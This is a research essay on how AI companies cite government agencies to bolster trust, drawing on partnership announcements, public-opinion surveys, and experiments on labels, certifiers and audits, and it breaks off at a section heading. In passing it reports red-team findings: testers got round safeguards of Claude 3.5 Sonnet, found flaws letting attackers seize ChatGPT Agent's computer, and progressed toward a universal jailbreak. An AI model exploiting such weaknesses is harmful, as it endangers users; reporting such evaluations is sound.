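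OpenAI has installed reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, for researchers at all three NNSA laboratories. It has also worked with Los Alamos to evaluate how scientists in a biology laboratory can safely use AI systems that handle images and sound as well as text. Such tests could be better than written questions, because a model may help most with the practical steps that a textbook leaves out. OpenAI's post about the evaluations describes their purpose and design but gives no results.

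NASA's best-known work with a frontier developer used a model to plan rover routes and did not involve testing it for dangers. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove a little over 450 metres across Mars in two trips, along routes that Claude had planned from orbital images. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover, checked the commands in a detailed simulation before sending them. Because of those checks, the drives are good evidence about NASA's engineering as well as the model's ability to do a difficult job. They are not evidence about whether Claude would help somebody make a weapon.

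The largest sums are in defence. In June and July 2025 the US defence department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement, which lets the department pay for prototypes outside most procurement rules. The department was buying the models for military work and published no safety findings with the awards, though it may have tested the models thoroughly. Its later quarrel with Anthropic over guardrails shows that a military customer can want fewer restrictions than the public does.

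| Partnership | Safety evidence | Text published with the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI with five developers | Yes, mainly on national security risks | No |
| AISI's access to models | Yes | No |
| British government memorandums | Little directly | Yes |
| Genesis Mission memorandums | None directly | No |
| NNSA with Anthropic | Yes, on nuclear misuse | No |
| Los Alamos with OpenAI | Potentially, on biology | No |
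| NASA's rover drives | None on misuse | No |
| Defence awards of 2025 | None published | No |

The only agreements the public can easily read therefore require hardly any testing. There are decent reasons for some of the secrecy, since a testing agreement may describe how a company protects an unreleased model. Few of those reasons apply to the clause readers most need, which determines who decides on publication.

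### How a memorandum becomes a partnership

The Genesis Mission shows how quickly descriptions of the agreements become stronger. The Department of Energy described the 24 signatories as organisations "interested in collaborating" in the first sentence of its announcement. Later on the same page, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the agreements "24 new research partnerships". Anthropic then announced a "multi-year partnership" that could affect work at all 17 national laboratories.

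Each statement is defensible. A company may have agreed on more than the department's general announcement conveys, and the word "potential" is accurate. But someone who reads only the last version will imagine a much firmer commitment than a declaration of interest. Officials also contributed to the exaggeration. Agencies want their programmes to look successful, so a company often doesn't need to exaggerate and can repeat what the government has announced.

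None of the three statements claims that anyone found a model safe. Announcements about tests are more delicate because the agency's name appears beside a safety claim. The table lists five cases, including the two June 2026 posts about Claude Fable 5.

| Document | Subject of the work | Time and access | Finding | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Biology, hacking, software development, safeguards | Limited time, before release | Testers got round the safeguards in most of the American tests | The two institutes |
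| OpenAI's post on ChatGPT Agent, September 2025 | Security of a model that operates a computer | Early access, then the released product | Two flaws; an attack that worked about half the time | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's post on the Energy Department, December 2025 | Safe use of AI in biology laboratories | Not given | None given | OpenAI |
| Launch post for Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguards | A brief period | AISI "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
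| Post on the return of Fable 5, June 2026 | Old and new safeguards against hacking | Not given | "Extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic |

ChatGPT Agent is the most encouraging case that a company reported. CAISI's testers found two weaknesses that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer the model was using, and OpenAI wrote that it fixed them within one business day. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse. NIST (2025) confirmed that the two agencies' work had led to concrete security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details.

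The bad findings in the table are more precise than the good one. OpenAI gave a success rate for the attack and a time for the repair, whereas Anthropic gave only an adjective for the strength of Fable 5's new safeguards. Five documents are far too few to establish a pattern, but there is a plausible reason for one. Details of a flaw that a company has already repaired make it look good, because they show that the testers were skilled and that the company listened. A flaw that it cannot repair is embarrassing and may be dangerous to describe. Readers who see only the repaired flaws will be accurately informed about each one but will think the overall findings are better than they are.

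System cards, the documents in which companies report a model's tests and risks at release, can be even briefer about agencies. In the card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic named the American and British institutes as independent testers before release. It listed the areas they tested, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and the model's ability to act on its own, but did not publish their scores. Readers learn that serious organizations examined these dangers, which is useful, but cannot tell from this whether the testers were reassured.

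### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, interviewed people who carry out or use evaluations, and examined existing evaluation reports. They concluded that a reader needs six kinds of context: who the evaluators are, what they set out to examine, their methods, the access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most reports left out important parts of this context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Most of the regulations and governance frameworks they examined also gave little guidance on reporting it.

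Readers can tell from Anthropic's sentence about CAISI and Fable 5 who did the evaluation and roughly what it covered, but they get almost no other context, not even whether CAISI approved the wording. A few more lines would have supplied most of that context without helping hackers.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a proposed standard for how companies report tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a company should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how people performed on the same questions, and how the result affected the company's decisions. Human performance is easy to overlook, but it affects how worrying a model's score is. A score of 60 per cent on virology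 questions is much more alarming if specialists score 40 per cent than if students score 80.

Both works were published in 2025, and companies may have improved since. Even under their remedy, a company could fill in every line of a reporting template and still describe a weak test, or report one test thoroughly and not disclose another. But a complete report lets outsiders notice when a test is weak. It also makes an agency's name less important, because readers who can see the method and the result can rely less on the reputation of whoever did the work.

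Documents are the best evidence of what an agency promised, what a company claimed, and how much the two differed. They can't show whether anyone believed the claim, because a policymaker may read "multi-year partnership" and give it no weight, and a customer may never read it.

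## Surveys of whom people trust on AI

A company can borrow trust from a government agency only if people trust the agency. Pollsters have often asked Americans whom they trust with AI. Technology companies do better than the federal government in some surveys and much worse in others. The results depend a good deal on what respondents are asked to trust the institution to do.

### Trust before ChatGPT

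In an early large survey, YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults online in June 2018 for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020). Each respondent rated their confidence in five institutions from a list of 15 "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and 49 per cent had as much in the US military, the two highest results.

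When asked about managing AI rather than developing it, 41 per cent of respondents had confidence in technology companies and only 26 per cent in the federal government. This question did not include the military, so the survey doesn't show whether people would have trusted it to oversee AI as well as to build it. Still, people may think poorly of "the government" but well of a particular part of it. By contrast, respondents trusted each named technology giant less than "tech companies" in general.

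Earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the institutions behind a technology were more likely to accept it. Zhang and Dafoe, however, found that trust in government, corporate or international bodies did not predict whether a respondent supported developing AI. This suggests that trust in an institution may not carry over to the technology, but it is weak evidence against borrowed legitimacy. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and their questionnaire described AI with examples such as spam filters and translation. A person can also support AI in general while doubting what a company says about a particular model.

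### Companies or the government

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, interviewed 2,036 Americans between 28 August and 4 September 2025. It asked how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". According to Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 56 per cent trusted independent experts, 50 per cent technology companies and 42 per cent federal agencies. The summary also gives 35 per cent for "the federal government", but this comes from a question about elected officials in Washington. The 42 per cent figure is therefore better for judging what a company gains from partnering with CAISI or NASA.

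Fathom favours independent bodies to verify AI systems, so a poll in which independent experts ranked first suits its own proposals. The wording also helped the experts rank first, since the option described them as "from groups representing the public interest". But other pollsters have found the same preference, so it is probably real.

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports higher figures from early 2026: 71 per cent for independent experts, 61 for technology companies and 51 for federal agencies. The figure for elected officials had barely changed, at 37 per cent, and the order of the groups stayed the same. The survey reached 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Rises of 9 to 15 points in five months are surprisingly large, and differences between the two surveys may explain some of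 the change.

Two other surveys asked about judging safety, which is closer to what a government evaluator does. In a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey, 72 per cent of adults thought independent experts should test AI systems before release (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fewer wanted the government or the companies themselves to do the testing.

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, while the export controls on Claude Fable 5 were in force. It asked whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe", the US government or Anthropic. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that respondents chose the government over Anthropic by about two to one, but 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

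| Survey | What respondents judged | Companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Confidence to manage AI in the public's interest | 41% | 26% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Trust to ensure proper guardrails | 50% | 42% (agencies) |
| Fathom, early 2026 | Trust to ensure proper guardrails | 61% | 51% (agencies) |
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | 37% | 48% |
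| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom they trust more to judge a model's safety | 14% (Anthropic) | 30% |

People trust companies more than the government to manage AI and set guardrails, perhaps because they think these tasks need technical skill. They trust the government more to judge whether a product is safe, where the company has an obvious interest in the answer. The surveys come from four polling organisations with different samples, so comparing them can't prove that this explains the difference. If it does, an agency may be able to lend a developer trust on safety even when people have a low opinion of government in general.

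Results also depend on which answers a poll offers. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry to oversee AI, more than chose any other option. But the poll split government into state governments (26 per cent), Congress (24) and the president (11), which together got 61 per cent. AI companies did much worse in a survey that Anthropic published in June 2026 than in Fathom's. Only 15 per cent trusted them to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43 per cent for independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. "Make decisions" may sound like a much broader power than ensuring guardrails.

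### Support for safety rules

Most Americans want rules for AI, including many who doubt that the government can write good ones. In the Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, found that 74 per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 76 per cent thought businesses were not open enough about how they used it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI; 65 per cent said too little, including 53 per cent of Republicans.

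In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. People may want the government to do more because they think it has done badly so far, so support for regulation is a poor measure of how much trust a company can borrow from a regulator.

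People also want more from testing than most companies now provide. In the Verasight survey, 89 per cent supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. A company that announces a government test without publishing the results meets only part of that demand, though people who skim the announcement may not notice.

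### Why partnerships look popular in one survey and not in another

RAND, an American research organisation, seems to have found that people like partnerships between government and business, while Fathom found that they have little confidence in them. RAND's survey, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. Excluding those who chose either of the last two answers, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

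In a Fathom survey a few months later, 43 per cent of respondents were confident that government and technology companies could work together on AI guardrails, and 47 per cent were not.

The two results are compatible, because RAND asked for a favourite and Fathom asked for a rating. Someone can prefer a partnership to every alternative and still expect it to do badly. RAND's most popular single answer was "none of the above", and the majority for partnerships excludes the people who gave that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 people answer "none of the above", 32 choose a partnership and 28 choose something else. Partnerships then have a majority among the 60 who made a choice. If those 32 and 11 of the others told Fathom they were confident, Fathom would report 43 per cent.

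The list of answers also favoured partnerships, since it included two of them and only one option for the US government. Some people who chose a multinational partnership may dislike the US government working with technology companies. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that the respondent distrusts everyone on the list, which would bring RAND's result closer to Fathom's.

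Fathom's other figures reduce the conflict further, because they do not show less trust in a partnership than in the government alone. Confidence in joint work was 43 per cent, about the same as trust in federal agencies alone, at 42 per cent, and higher than trust in elected officials. The surveys still disagree about companies, which did better alone than with the government in Fathom's survey but worse than partnerships in RAND's. The different tasks may explain this, since operating a very powerful AI system is a larger responsibility than helping with guardrails. A change in public opinion is a less likely explanation, because Fathom's figure for joint work was 41 per cent in 2024. To settle the matter, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half a different version of the question.

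Neither question describes the partnerships that companies advertise. RAND's respondents chose who should run advanced AI, while a memorandum with the Energy Department leaves the company in charge of its models. A company can't fairly cite RAND's result as public approval of such an agreement.

### Which agencies have trust to lend

Trust in the federal government as a whole is too broad a measure to predict what a company gains from one agency's name. YouGov asked 1,063 adult citizens from 9 to 11 February 2026 how trustworthy they considered each of 25 federal agencies. The scores below, from YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), are the percentage who called an agency trustworthy minus the percentage who called it untrustworthy.

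| Agency | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | +41 | +49 | +32 | +43 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | +34 | +40 | +30 | +33 |
| Census Bureau | +19 | +27 | +12 | +21 |
| National Institutes of Health | +6 | +11 | +2 | +6 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | +5 | +24 | −2 | −3 |
| Department of Defense | +2 | −34 | −12 | +54 |
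| National Security Agency | 0 | −20 | −15 | +38 |

Only the National Park Service scored higher than NASA, which did well with members of both parties. NASA may therefore be able to lend an AI developer much more trust than "the government" can, although it knows less than CAISI about whether a model is dangerous. The two health agencies show that scientific work does not guarantee a good score.

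YouGov did not ask about NIST, the Energy Department or the national laboratories. NOAA and the Census Bureau, which like NIST are technical bodies inside the Commerce Department, had positive scores in every party, so NIST might too. But 16 per cent of respondents had no opinion of NOAA, even though it forecasts the weather, and NIST is probably less familiar. These surveys questioned only Americans, so they can't show whether the British public trusts AISI or has heard of it.

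The Defense Department's score near zero combines two opposite opinions. Half of Democrats called the department untrustworthy and only 16 per cent called it trustworthy, so a defence contract that reassures a Republican might make a Democrat trust the company less. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* also describes voters as deeply sceptical of very large federal AI contracts, though they may be objecting partly to the cost.

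These opinions can change quickly when the presidency changes hands. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults from 29 July to 10 August about how much they trusted federal agencies for information about the government. Between 2024, under a Democratic president, and 2026, under a Republican one, the share with at least moderate trust fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats and rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in February 2026 on whether the government could regulate AI effectively. The same partnership could therefore improve a company's standing with Democrats under one president and with Republicans under another.

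Some evidence suggests that people separate their view of the administration from their view of AI testing. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38 per cent to 9 in the Fable 5 dispute, but Democrats as a group also trusted the government more, despite their distrust of the administration. The question set the government and Anthropic against each other, however, and people might react differently to an announcement that the two were working together.

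### From trust in an agency to belief in a claim

People can trust an institution without its name changing what they believe about a company's product, and many customers will never learn about the partnership.

More relevantly, AP-NORC asked how likely people were to consider information factual if various bodies had verified it. Forty-nine per cent were extremely or very likely to do so if scientists had verified it, compared with 39 per cent for an academic institution, 19 per cent for federal agencies and 13 per cent for a business. Taken literally, these figures imply that a federal agency's word would convince few people whom a business could not already convince, while a company that could cite "government scientists" might convince considerably more.

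But people are often wrong about what would persuade them, and the question did not mention AI or a company with a commercial interest. Experiments can test more directly what persuades people. One is a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which researchers randomly varied the details of oversight arrangements.

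## Experiments on seals, certifiers and audits

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign what each person sees. They might show 500 people an AI product with a certification label and another 500 the same product without one. Because chance decides who sees the label, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, trust in government and anything else that might affect their answers. If the people who saw the label trust the product more, by a margin that chance would rarely produce, the label is the likely cause. A survey can't establish this, because people who like certified products may already be more trusting.

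A conjoint experiment tests several features at once. Each person chooses between two profiles, then repeats this with new pairs. A computer picks the features of every profile at random. To measure the effect of one feature, researchers take all the profiles that had it, whatever their other features, and calculate how often people chose them. If the feature makes no difference, people choose those profiles about half the time.

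Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from government authorities or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

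People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap between government and technology firms was only about a quarter as large, and it varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The seven countries together also had no clear preference on AI in the workplace.

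This is weak support for the idea that a government's name persuades people by itself. But the question was who should write the rules, and people may answer differently when asked whose word they would accept about a product. Someone might want technology firms to write the rules because they understand the technology, and still want an outsider to check the results.

### Labels on AI products

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), the first study of how certification labels affect trust in AI, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about an existing Swiss label for digital services and rated the same uses again, supposing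 that the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

The study probably overestimates these increases because it had no control group. Everyone answered the same question before and after seeing the label, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The foundation that owns the label also paid a small part of the study's costs, but it had no role in the design or analysis.

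The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability of the service and fair treatment of users. They do not cover how often the AI gives the right answer, yet people trusted the AI more to diagnose illnesses and judge loan applications when it carried the label. Some of that increase is reasonable, since a system that leaks medical records is untrustworthy however accurate it is. But several of the 12 interviewees noticed that accuracy was missing, and some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

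In three later studies reported in *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to see a label or not. The first study had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. They read about MyJob, an invented AI system that decides which job applicants get an interview. On seven-point scales, the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points and willingness to use it by 1.10.

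The second study had 232 participants and compared two labels with no label at all. A simple label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 2.06 points, more than twice as much as in the first study. The product and recruitment method were the same in both studies, so the exact size of either effect is unreliable. A longer label, which listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, raised trust by 2.63 points, although it only told participants more about what the assessment covered and gave no results. If people read system cards the same way, a list of the dangers that government institutes tested for, like the one in the card for Claude Opus 4, would raise trust even if the card reported no findings from those tests.

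The third study is the strongest. It had 846 participants, nearly all in the United Kingdom, and the researchers set quotas to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant rated two invented systems in turn. The first system had the longer label for about half the participants and no label for the rest. The second had no label for anyone.

| Average rating out of 7 | First system, labelled | First system, unlabelled | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, after an unlabelled one |
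|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised trust in the system that had it, by about as much for university admissions and hiring as for music and television recommendations. It also made people think an unlabelled system they saw next was less competent, and made them less willing to use it. The difference in trust in the unlabelled system's goodwill was too small to rule out chance.

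If the same happens with frontier AI developers, a company that announces government testing may reduce trust in rivals that have had none. The effect would probably be smaller, because the researchers explicitly told participants that the unlabelled systems had not received a certification label. Companies rarely announce that no agency has tested their model, and many people don't notice the omission. The explicit notice may also have lowered trust in the unlabelled systems, which would exaggerate the label's measured effect.

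None of these studies isolates the effect of borrowed trust. Participants in the third study read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the product against criteria from a European Commission expert group. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to trust the product more. Everyone who saw the label read the whole explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the Commission's name from the effect of the experts' check.

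### Who should certify

To measure how a certifier's identity affects people's approval, researchers have to keep the check the same and change only who does it. Blösser and Weihrauch did this with 404 people in the United Kingdom in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*. They told all participants that the certifier would test AI systems against the same international standards, and randomly assigned each person to one of four certifiers: a government institution, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial auditor, or the company itself through a self-declaration. Participants rated how much they would approve of that certifier for eight uses of AI, including the allocation of social housing, predictive policing and medical imaging.

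On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for the NGO, 4.19 for the commercial auditor and 4.17 for self-declaration. The government's lead was statistically significant over the commercial auditor and self-declaration, but not over the NGO. This small advantage appeared only in health and public safety. For social benefits and finance, the choice of certifier made no clear difference.

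Blösser and Weihrauch chose the United Kingdom partly because trust in government is low there, so the advantage may be larger elsewhere in Europe. The Swiss participants ranked the options similarly. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49 per cent named the government, 37 per cent an NGO and 5 per cent a company. Both studies measured whom people wanted to do the checking. Neither showed participants a finished certificate, so they can't establish that a government's certificate would make people believe a company's claim.

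The near tie between commercial auditors and self-declaration is surprising, because an outside auditor has at least some distance from the company. A survey experiment on AI audits with 3,002 participants, reported in a conference abstract, found instead that firms gained credit for having an audit, and more credit if the audit was external than if they did it themselves.

The methods may explain the disagreement. The larger experiment included a conjoint, in which people compare options side by side and can easily see which audits are external. In the British experiment, each person saw only one certifier. Readers of a company's announcement about an outside evaluator usually have nothing to compare it with either, so they may not give the evaluator the extra credit they would in a direct comparison.

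### Election audits

After an American election, officials often recount a sample of ballots to check the result. Most voters never see the ballots and have to rely on the news that somebody checked, just as most users of an AI model never see its test data. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on such audits with a sample of 2,000 Americans.

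In the conjoint experiment, each person saw three pairs of counties and chose the county whose election results gave them more confidence. The researchers varied six features at random:

- who ran the audit: local officials, state officials or an outside contractor
- the share of votes it covered: 1, 5 or 10 per cent
- the difference it found from the original count: 0, 10 or 100 ballots
- what happened to the findings: officials posted them publicly, gave them to the media or did not share them
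- the winner's party
- the office, either president or school board

Whether a county published its audit findings had the largest effect on people's confidence in it. Confidence was highest when the county posted the findings publicly and lowest when it kept them private. People also had more confidence when the audit covered more votes and when an outside contractor ran it. Audits by state or local officials had no discernible effect on confidence.

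The number of errors had no consistent effect. Counties where the audit found a difference of 10 ballots did slightly better than average, while those with a difference of zero or 100 ballots were indistinguishable from average. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that how officials conduct an audit matters much more than what it finds, unless it finds exceptionally large errors.

Republicans and independents strongly favoured outside contractors, but Democrats trusted them less. The researchers attribute this to the aftermath of the 2020 election, when Republicans in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to review the results and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. "Independent" therefore meant different things to different voters, and voters could also disagree about whether an AI evaluator is independent if they associate it with one party.

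The other experiment tested whether news of an audit helps. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing more. The other three also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Two of those three read that one state's audit had found a difference in the vote count, which was 0.02 per cent for one group and 1 per cent for the other.

Telling people only that audits had taken place did not raise their confidence. Adding the size of the error slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, even when the error was 1 per cent, but did not discernibly raise confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. When the researchers included people who had failed attention checks, only the version reporting a 0.02 per cent error still made a significant difference.

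The results of the two experiments are compatible. Every county in the conjoint experiment had an audit, so that experiment shows which kinds of audit people prefer, but not whether mentioning an audit is better than not mentioning one. Together, the experiments suggest that a vague reference to checking does little to convince people, while details make a check convincing even when those details include mistakes.

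*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* reports a later experiment that supports part of this. The experiment randomly assigned people to see a visual summary of a real audit's process, its results or both, or a graphic about recycling. All three summaries increased the share of people confident in the audited jurisdiction's elections, including the one that showed only the process. The extra confidence seemed to apply only to the elections that the audit covered. If trust in AI is equally specific, a government test of one model would do little to increase trust in the company's other models.

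### If people judge AI tests in the same way

A reader who is equally confident whether testers found no flaws or 100 is not using the findings. If people respond to AI tests this way, a company with a dangerous model could gain as much from a respected tester as a company with a safe one. Companies would then normally borrow the tester's legitimacy when testing is announced, even if the announcement is accurate and complete.

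One reason to doubt that the result carries over to AI models is that ignoring small errors can be sensible in an election. If a candidate won by 50,000 votes, a mistake of 100 does not matter. An AI model's safeguards have no such margin, because one reliable way around them may be enough for an attacker. People might understand this and react more strongly to a flaw in a model. Still, the conjoint experiment gave no winning margins, and 100 votes could easily decide a school board race, so at least some participants were probably not thinking about whether the errors mattered.

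The second reason is that government has a different role in each case. State and local officials run elections, so when they audit the count they are checking government's own work, and the contractor was the only outsider in the experiment. Government is the outsider when it evaluates a company's AI model, so people who preferred a contractor for its independence might prefer CAISI or AISI for the same reason.

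If publishing the findings raises confidence more than anything else, and modest flaws reduce it only a little, companies have less to fear from full disclosure than they may think. OpenAI's post about the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent may have reduced trust in the company only a little, or even increased it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have attached a named agency to a frontier developer's claim that its model is safe. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers would write four versions of one announcement of a new model, all with the same safety claim, and show each participant one version at random.

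| Version | What readers learn about the agency's work |
|---|---|
| No mention of the agency | Nothing |
| "Partner of" the agency | That the two work together in some way |
| "Tested by" the agency | That a test took place, but not how it went |
| "Tested by" the agency, "with these results" | What the agency tested and what it found |

Participants would then estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that the safety claim is true. If "partner of" produced higher estimates than no mention, nearly all of that increase would be borrowed legitimacy. The difference between estimates from participants who saw "tested by" and those who saw the full results would show how much a company gains by naming the tester and leaving out the findings.

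The version with results needs two forms, one with good findings and one with poor findings. If both produced the same level of trust, the pattern from the election audits would hold for AI. Readers can also misjudge a technical result, so the researchers should ask independent experts how much each set of findings should change a person's estimate.

To detect implied endorsement, the researchers could also ask participants whether the agency approved the model's release and whether it checked if the model deceives its users. Anyone who answers yes after reading only "partner of" has inferred something the announcement didn't claim. The researchers could also vary the agency, such as by comparing NASA with CAISI. Including an invented agency with an official-sounding name would show how much of the effect comes from the name alone.

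The experiment would need up to about 3,000 people, roughly as many as the experiment on AI audits. This assumes that estimates vary as widely as the trust ratings in the Swiss study, which had standard deviations of 24 and 31 points before people saw the label. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions, the researchers would then need roughly 370 to 600 people for each of the five versions, counting both sets of results.

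Using a real company would avoid a weakness of the label studies. Nobody has used MyJob or has an opinion of the firm behind it, so participants had almost nothing but the label to judge it by. Many people have used ChatGPT and already have a view of it, so an agency's name would probably influence them less. But researchers can't responsibly invent bad test results about a real product and leave participants believing them. They could tell participants afterwards that the results were invented, or use findings that an agency has already published, such as those in the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

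Participants in online studies also read unusually carefully. Researchers pay many of them to read a short text, and often exclude those who fail an attention check. A customer may never scroll down to the sentence about the agency, so an experiment that puts it in the middle of a long announcement would give a more realistic, and probably smaller, estimate of its effect.

Trust measured after a single reading is also a poor guide to lasting trust. In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, videos about election security raised Americans' trust in elections, but the increase had disappeared a week later. Readers might forget an agency's name as quickly. But companies can mention a partnership in every announcement for years, and no experiment with one exposure can measure the effect of that repetition.

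All these studies questioned members of the public, so the largest gap is the lack of evidence on policymakers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred government to technology firms more strongly than others did. If officials are similar, an agency's name may influence them more than it influences the average voter. But officials can also ask the agency what it found, and some of them know how little a memorandum requires. Researchers could show the same versions to legislative staff and to civil servants who buy software. Both groups are easier to recruit than elected politicians and more likely to read a company's safety claims for work.

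## What investors, companies and lawmakers did after agencies got involved

Venture capital funds lose money when the young companies they invest in fail, so their decisions are better evidence of whether an agency's name influences people than answers to a questionnaire. There appears to be no study of how government testing affects investment in frontier AI developers. But economists have spent decades on the similar question of whether winning a government research grant makes investors think better of a small company.

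### Energy grants

Companies that win grants often go on to raise more money, but they may have been better companies to begin with. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem by using confidential records from the US Energy Department, which gives grants under the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme.

The department runs competitions on narrow subjects, such as solar-powered desalination. Outside experts review the applications, officials rank the applicants, and a separate office decides how many will get money. On average, about ten companies apply and fewer than two win. The officials don't know the cut-off when they rank the companies, so the lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser should be similar. If the winner then does better, the grant is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

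*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the study's earlier version, reports that a first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent. More than half of the increase came within a year. Investors might have taken the grant as a sign that government experts thought well of the company, or the money itself might have helped.

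To separate the two, Howell first tested whether the department could tell good companies from bad. Investors see who won but not the ranking, so if officials could judge quality, the companies they ranked higher should have done better later, even among the winners. Winners did do better than losers, but rank did not predict any further success. In competitions with one award, the company ranked first was much more likely to raise venture capital than the company ranked second. In competitions with two awards, the first and second did equally well, and the gap appeared between the second and the third.

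Winners of the programme's first grant can apply for a second, worth up to $1 million. The second grant involves another round of selection, so under the certification theory it should have impressed investors again, but it had no consistent effect on venture capital. This result also counts against the idea that companies just needed cash, since the second grant was far larger.

Nearly all of the 30 or so investors whom Howell interviewed said they learned little from the grants. One called them "completely immaterial" unless they gave a company time to prove that its idea worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes electricity from ocean waves, for example, won its first grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines, and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive credited the tests and thought the grant had no value as an endorsement. Patent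 counts also fit the explanation that grants helped by funding such work, because winners of a first grant produced nearly three times as many patents within three years as applicants who lost.

The ranking test shows that an award contained no useful information about quality, so a rational investor should have ignored it. But the test doesn't rule out borrowed legitimacy. Howell acknowledges that an irrational investor might have been impressed anyway, which would be a nearly pure case of it.

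The evidence against this possibility comes from the interviews and the second grants, and both have weaknesses. People who are interviewed may not know what swayed them. Of the companies that raised venture capital within two years of their first grant, 55 per cent didn't apply for a second, so the second competition drew heavily on companies that investors had already passed over. Howell is suitably cautious, concluding that certification "likely does not explain" the effect.

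### A seal without money

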